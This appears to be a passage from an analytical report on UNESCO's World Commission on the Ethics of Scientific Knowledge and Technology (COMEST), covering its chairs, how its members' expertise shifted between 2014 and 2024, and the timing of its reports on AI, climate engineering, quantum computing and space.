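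Some UNESCO texts contain similar ideas. The preamble to the 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence refers to AI's influence on human thinking, interaction and decision-making, which is close to a statement of mediation. Verbeek was a vice-chair of the expert group that drafted it. However, many other experts and governments worked on the text, and many people who have never read Verbeek believe that AI affects how people think.

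COMEST's online round table in November 2022, "Will Technology Outdate Humankind?", offers more direct but mixed evidence. The invited speaker, Olya Kudina, had a doctorate in the philosophy of technology from Twente. In her abstract, she rejected the title's question and argued that people and technologies develop together. Amedeo Santosuosso, a law professor and COMEST member, also expected humans and machines to evolve together, but put more weight on social, ethical and legal rules to control the machines. Shinwari, by contrast, warned about losing control of new technologies and about their malicious use.

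In its description of the event, the commission asked whether machines would surpass human abilities and how to stop them replacing people in vital decisions. These questions present humans and technology largely as rivals, a view that mediation theory is meant to correct. The commission also asked how technologies could become "human partners", which is closer to Verbeek's position. COMEST's discussions included his ideas, but the commission had not adopted them as its doctrine.

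Verbeek's influence may have been clearer in the choice of subjects for public events. Bélaud's *WFEO Secretariat report* (2019), written for a federation of engineering organisations, describes a UNESCO round table on the changing relationship between AI and humans. Verbeek led it as COMEST's chair and had also led the previous year's session. The commission kept working on its older concerns as well. According to Sydnes, it was finishing a study on the ethics of land use in 2021.

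### Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem and the current chair

Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem heads the philosophy department at the University of Pretoria. Like Fenstad, she has a background in logic. Her doctoral thesis used model theory, a branch of mathematical logic, to analyse the structure of scientific theories. She now works mainly on the ethics of AI, including social robots and the use of data, and is interested in global regulation that respects cultural differences. This work helped prepare her to chair the group that drafted the AI Recommendation.

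In November 2022, when she moderated the round table, she was COMEST's rapporteur and Sang Wook Yi was a vice-chair. UNESCO's paper for the event does not name the chair. Verbeek's term had ended in 2021, according to the University of Twente, so someone else probably led the commission for about the next two years.

*Responsible by Design* (September 2025), a page from the Dutch think tank HCSS, confirms that Ruttkamp-Bloem later became chair. Her biography on the page seems to be older, because it describes the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, which was set up in October 2023, as "newly convened". COMEST elects its Bureau at ordinary sessions, and its sessions in September 2022 and September 2024 were both extraordinary, so she most likely became chair at an ordinary session in 2023.

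It is unclear who has chaired COMEST since the 2026 appointments. If the commission kept to its two-year cycle, it elected a new Bureau in 2025, which would normally serve until 2027. Ruttkamp-Bloem was free to stand again, and UNESCO's 2024 list shows her membership running to the end of 2027, so she may still be chair. The University of Ottawa's announcement of Chidi Oguamanam's appointment in August 2026 does not mention a chair.

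## How the members' expertise has changed

COMEST gained several specialists in digital technology between about 2014 and August 2024, so the common claim that its expertise moved in that direction is partly right. The group of life scientists shrank to make room for them, but the group of environmental specialists did not. Nearly as many of the commission's recent reports have been on water, land and climate as on digital technology.

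In 2021, Sydnes described COMEST's extensive work on digital topics but did not examine the members' fields. A commission can study AI without AI specialists, so the membership lists are separate evidence of whether the members' expertise has changed.

### Comparing the lists of 2014 and 2024

COMEST's list from about the start of 2014 has 17 names and one vacancy, because the person UNESCO had invited declined for health reasons. UNESCO's list from August 2024 has 18 names, none of which are on the earlier list.

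In the table below, each person counts once, under the main subject of their work at the date of the list. Subject takes priority over academic discipline, so an environmental sociologist counts under the environment and a philosopher who mainly studies AI counts under digital technology. Giving a talk or joining a working group on a subject is not enough to place someone under it.

| Main subject | About 2014 | August 2024 |
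|---|---|---|
| Digital technology | 0 | 4: El Fallah Seghrouchni, Juárez Mojica, Kettemann, Ruttkamp-Bloem |
| Climate and environment | 3: Kelbessa, Parizeau, Sene | 4: Camilloni, Chen, Gamborg, Schubert |
| Life sciences and bioethics | 4: al-Ali, Dai, Kollárová, Sommer | 1: Patrão Neves |
| Philosophy, and the history and social study of science | 6: Hong, Ibana, Mittelstraß, Omladič, Richardson, Vessuri | 5: Dolenc, Iseda, Mavhunga, Stockelova, Yi |
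| Law, economics, other sciences and science policy | 4: Andriamananjara, Busquin, Jarbawi, Rao | 3: Hamzé, Ocampo, Santosuosso |
| Unclear | 0 | 1: Bakuwa |

The 2014 column is more reliable because that list includes a short biography of each member. The 2024 column relies partly on employers' pages and event programmes. For Chen, Dolenc, Hamzé, Iseda, Juárez Mojica, Mavhunga, Ocampo, Patrão Neves and Stockelova, it relies on general knowledge of their careers and is provisional. Bakuwa's entry mentions journals of applied philosophy and the humanities, which suggests a field but does not confirm it.

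The main result does not depend on the provisional cases. Without Juárez Mojica, the 2024 list would still have three digital specialists, compared with none in 2014. Removing Chen would leave three environmental specialists on each list.

The comparison may somewhat exaggerate the increase in digital expertise, because the 2014 biographies are only a few sentences long and could omit an interest in computing that a fuller source would mention. The member closest to being a technology specialist was Hong Sungook, a Korean scholar in the history and philosophy of science who sat on the council of the Society for the History of Technology. Philippe Busquin had chaired the European Parliament's body for assessing scientific and technological options, but he trained as a nuclear physicist.

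### The decline of the life sciences

The four life scientists in 2014 were Khalid al-Ali, a human geneticist from Qatar; Dai Jianwu, a Chinese developmental biologist; Marta Kollárová, a Slovak biochemist; and Susana Sommer, an Argentine biologist who wrote about assisted reproduction and biotechnology. By 2024 the closest equivalent was Maria Patrão Neves, a Portuguese philosopher who works on bioethics.

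This decline probably began before the digital specialists arrived. The terms of al-Ali, Dai and Kollárová ended on 31 December 2013, and only Dai was eligible for another. It also makes sense for COMEST to have fewer life scientists because UNESCO has a separate bioethics committee, though that committee already existed when COMEST had four.

Five countries had a member on both lists, and none went from a life scientist to a digital specialist. Argentina and China each went from a biologist to a climate specialist. Germany went from Jürgen Mittelstraß, a philosopher of science, to Julia Schubert, who studies the politics of climate engineering. The South Korean and Slovenian members on both lists worked in philosophy or the history of science. All four digital specialists came from countries with no member in 2014. COMEST has no national seats and the numbers are small, so the pattern could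 be due to chance, but it is further evidence that digital expertise did not replace environmental expertise.

### Women, regions and academic titles

| | About 2014 | August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 5 of 17 | 8 of 18 |
| Europe | 4 | 7 |
| United States and Canada | 2 | 0 |
| Latin America | 2 | 3 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 4 | 3 |
| Africa | 3 | 3 |
| Arab states | 2 | 2 |

The table places Morocco with the Arab states, as UNESCO does in its regional groups.

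The share of women rose from 29 to 44 percent as the members' expertise changed. In 2024, five of the eight digital and environmental specialists were women, compared with three of the other ten members. It is unclear whether the Director-General intended the newer kinds of expertise to bring a better gender balance.

Europe made the largest regional gain. India and the Philippines had members in 2014, but the three Asian members in 2024 came from China, Japan and South Korea. UNESCO lists members by country rather than workplace, so it shows none from North America even though some have worked in the United States. Adriana Ocampo, a planetary geologist listed under Colombia, made her career at the US space agency NASA. Chakanetsa Mavhunga, a historian of African science and technology listed under Zimbabwe, teaches at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

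The 2024 members also look more academic. UNESCO gives 13 of them the title of professor and four the title of doctor. Only Juárez Mojica has neither. The 2014 commission included a former European research commissioner, a retired supreme court judge and the head of a Palestinian welfare organisation. But titles don't show all of a member's experience. Amedeo Santosuosso, for example, is a law professor who was also a judge. If the change is real, it matters because COMEST advises decision-makers, and fewer of its members would have been decision-makers themselves.

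### The members who work on digital technology

Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni is the only computer scientist among the digital specialists. According to Sorbonne University's *Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni appointed to UNESCO's World Commission on the Ethics* (2020), she led the university's research group on multi-agent systems and co-led work on AI and data science at its computer science laboratory. A multi-agent system consists of several programs or robots that handle separate tasks but have to coordinate, such as delivery robots sharing a warehouse. These systems raise the ethical question of who is responsible when harm results from the way they interact, which does not arise with a single machine.

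*Concept note of the World Commission on the Ethics of Scientific Knowledge* (Kettemann, 2024) lists Matthias Kettemann, a lawyer, as head of a research group on "Global Constitutionalism and the Internet" at HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin. Global constitutionalism is the idea that principles usually found in national constitutions, such as limits on power and the protection of rights, should also apply beyond the state. Online, that might mean asking what a private platform owes a user whose account it closes.

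Javier Juárez Mojica was a commissioner at Mexico's telecommunications regulator, so he knows digital policy from writing and enforcing the rules. The fourth member of the group is Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, who worked on AI ethics before she became chair.

Santosuosso and Sang Wook Yi are borderline cases. Santosuosso studies law and new technologies, including AI. Yi is a philosopher of science at Hanyang University in Seoul who helped to draft UNESCO's AI Recommendation. Counting both as digital experts would raise the total to six, a third of the commission.

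Both men have also worked on climate for COMEST. IUSS Pavia's *Climate Change and Sustainable Development* (2023) contains the programme of a symposium that the commission organised with the Italian university on 5 May 2023. Santosuosso spoke on climate engineering and global law, and Yi spoke on the distinction between acting and not acting as a criterion in climate choices. This distinction matters because people may hold a government more responsible for a drought caused by deliberately cooling the planet than for letting warming continue, even if the warming harms more people.

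Ruttkamp-Bloem presented an ethical framework for climate strategies at the same event. Only two of the six COMEST members on the programme, Inés Camilloni and Schubert, were climate specialists. A member's field therefore gives only a rough idea of their work on the commission.

The programme also partly fills the gap in the record of chairs after 2021. It lists Peter-Paul Verbeek as chairperson in May 2023, so he probably served a second mandate and handed over to Ruttkamp-Bloem at the ordinary session that September.

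### The members who work on climate and the environment

The environmental group's expertise changed more than its size, which grew by one at most. Its three members in 2014 worked on the environment broadly. Marie-Hélène Parizeau combined environmental with medical ethics. Workineh Kelbessa Golga, an Ethiopian philosopher, was on the executive committee of an association for development ethics and on an advisory board of the journal *Environmental Ethics*. Abdoulaye Sene was an environmental sociologist in Dakar who chaired a group of French-speaking African specialists in environmental ethics.

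By 2024, three of the four worked specifically on climate, and all three had joined in 2022. Camilloni is a climate scientist at the University of Buenos Aires. Chen Ying studies climate policy, including the governance of climate engineering, at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. Schubert, then at Speyer University, spoke in Pavia about the role of scientific expertise in policy-making. The fourth, Christian Gamborg of Denmark, works on the ethics of managing animals and natural resources.

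Camilloni brought specialist knowledge of climate research, but ethics was new to her, she told Carolyn Gramling in Science News' *A new UN report lays out an ethical framework for climate engineering*. She had been a lead author of a chapter in the 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. One part of it discussed climate engineering. She said scientists from richer countries already had positions on the subject, while those from the Global South were "just witnessing this discussion".

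She then studied how reflecting sunlight away from Earth might affect rivers in the La Plata Basin, a heavily populated part of South America that depends on hydropower. She said her group was the first to study this in the region, but that it used only one climate model. She later became a vice-chair of the IPCC working group on the physical science of climate, according to the IAI, an intergovernmental institute for research on global change in the Americas.

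Experts of this kind can have an interest in what COMEST recommends. The Degrees Initiative's *Inés Camilloni contributes to UNESCO ethics report on SRM* describes Camilloni as one of the scientists the initiative funds, and she was also a resident in Harvard's solar geoengineering research programme. In its report on climate engineering, COMEST called for more "indoor research" (computer simulations and social analysis). A critic could object that a scientist who receives money for this research helped to recommend more of it.

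The objection has some merit, but a commission that excluded everyone with such funding would struggle to find anyone who understood the subject. Camilloni also said the report prioritized cutting emissions and treated outdoor experiments, which release particles into the air, as more controversial. Other members had to agree to the text. Disclosing these interests in the report would be a better safeguard than excluding the specialists.

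### COMEST's topics since 1999

The information society was one of COMEST's first subjects, and a report on space policy followed in 2000. *World Commission on the Ethics of Scientific Knowledge and Technology* records a much wider agenda at the Rio de Janeiro session in December 2003, including biotechnology and nanotechnology. The commission's later environmental work included a set of reports on climate principles between 2010 and 2015, according to the UK National Commission for UNESCO's *Report of the World Commission on the Ethics of Scientific Knowledge*.

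COMEST built its reputation for work on digital technology through a series of reports that began with one on robotics in 2017. It followed this with a preliminary study on AI in 2019 and, in 2021, a report on the Internet of Things, meaning everyday objects, from heating controls to medical sensors, that collect and exchange data. In September 2025 the commission added a report on quantum computing, which uses quantum physics to solve certain problems much faster than ordinary computers and may eventually break some of today's encryption.

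COMEST also continued to report on the environment, covering water in 2018, land use in 2021 and climate engineering in 2023. Climate engineering includes removing carbon dioxide from the air and reflecting more sunlight back into space. The known major reports from 2017 to 2025 include four on digital technology, three on the environment and one, adopted in 2025, on space. The robotics report fits only partly under digital technology, since many of the ethical problems it covered concerned weapons.

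Descriptions of COMEST's work changed more slowly. The University of Twente in 2016 and Sorbonne University in 2020 listed almost the same areas: the environment, nanotechnology and other new technologies, the information society, science ethics and gender. Neither mentioned AI, although COMEST had finished its AI study a year before Sorbonne's announcement. Both universities probably reused UNESCO's standard wording, so their descriptions are poor evidence of what COMEST was doing at the time.

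### Whether topics or members came first

If specialists brought their subjects with them, they should have joined before COMEST took up those subjects. The dates mostly point the other way.

| Topic | Start of COMEST's interest | Report finished | Related members and start of term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotics | 2012 | 2017 | Verbeek, 2016 |
| AI | Unclear | February 2019 | Juárez Mojica, Santosuosso and Yi, 2018; El Fallah Seghrouchni and Ruttkamp-Bloem, 2020 |
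| Internet of Things | Unclear | 2021 | Juárez Mojica, 2018; El Fallah Seghrouchni, 2020 |
| Climate engineering | Unclear; climate ethics by 2010 | 2023 | Camilloni, Chen and Schubert, 2022 |
| Quantum computing | September 2023 | September 2025 | Kettemann, 2024 |
| Space exploration | September 2023 | September 2025 | Ocampo, 2024 |

The clearest early case is robotics, which Pugwash suggested as a topic in 2012. That was four years before Verbeek joined and six years before the first of the digital specialists on the 2024 list did. Verbeek therefore could not have introduced the topic as a member, though he could have helped to write the report.

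It is harder to tell whether new members led the commission to take up AI. El Fallah Seghrouchni and Ruttkamp-Bloem arrived after the preliminary study, so their appointments cannot explain why the commission began it. Juárez Mojica, Santosuosso and Yi joined in 2018, a year before the study was completed, and any of them could have pressed for the topic. But governments and companies around the world were discussing AI by then, and COMEST had just finished its work on robots, so it could easily have taken up the subject without new members.

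The quantum computing report has the best-documented timetable. According to Kettemann's *Report of the World Commission on the Ethics of Scientific Knowledge* (2025), COMEST set up the working group in September 2023. The group met online in April and May 2024, questioned outside experts at a private hearing on 13 May and presented a concept note that September. It collected written comments from other specialists in February 2025, and the commission adopted the report on 17 September.

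According to Kettemann (2024), in *Report of the World Commission on the Ethics of Scientific Knowledge*, the working group for the space report was formed at the same session in September 2023, and the expert hearing took place on 21 May 2024. The commission adopted the report on 18 September 2025, although the listing dates it to 2024.

COMEST chose both subjects before Kettemann and Ocampo began their terms, but the groups did most of their work afterwards. The Director-General may have appointed an internet lawyer and a planetary geologist partly because the commission had just chosen subjects in their fields. No source confirms this, and consultations on new members may have begun before the September session. Kettemann's institute lists him as an author of both reports, so here too a member worked on more than his own specialism.

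COMEST had already worked on climate for more than a decade when three specialists joined in 2022, but they may have introduced the narrower topic of climate engineering. However, if the climate engineering report took as long as those on quantum computing and space, the commission would have started it in about 2021, before they joined.

In most cases, COMEST probably chose a topic first, and later appointments strengthened its knowledge of the subject. New members also influenced the choice of topics, because they could propose the next one. Hearings and written consultations helped in both cases, since COMEST could start work without waiting for a specialist member.

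### Oguamanam and the commission after 2025

Chidi Oguamanam, the law professor who joined in 2026, does not fit the pattern of a shift toward digital expertise. Under the rule used for the two lists, his work on intellectual property and Indigenous knowledge counts as law. He founded ABS Canada, which promotes "access and benefit-sharing". Under this principle, for example, a company that develops a medicine from a plant whose use it learned from an Indigenous community should give the community a say in the project and a share of the profits.

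His field is relevant to COMEST's work on both digital technology and the environment. The University of Ottawa connects it with biotechnology, AI, data-driven innovation and pressure on the environment, and he belongs to university research centres for technology law, health law and environmental law. Training an AI system on recordings of traditional knowledge raises much the same questions of consent and payment as the company's medicine. These questions also suit a commission that has tried to include views from outside the richest countries.

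COMEST lost digital expertise when the 2025 terms ended, because Juárez Mojica and the two borderline cases, Santosuosso and Yi, had to leave. Of the 2024 digital specialists, only Kettemann can stay after 2027. Camilloni, Chen and Schubert were eligible for second terms running to 2029. Unless the new appointments include more digital specialists, climate specialists could outnumber them by 2028.
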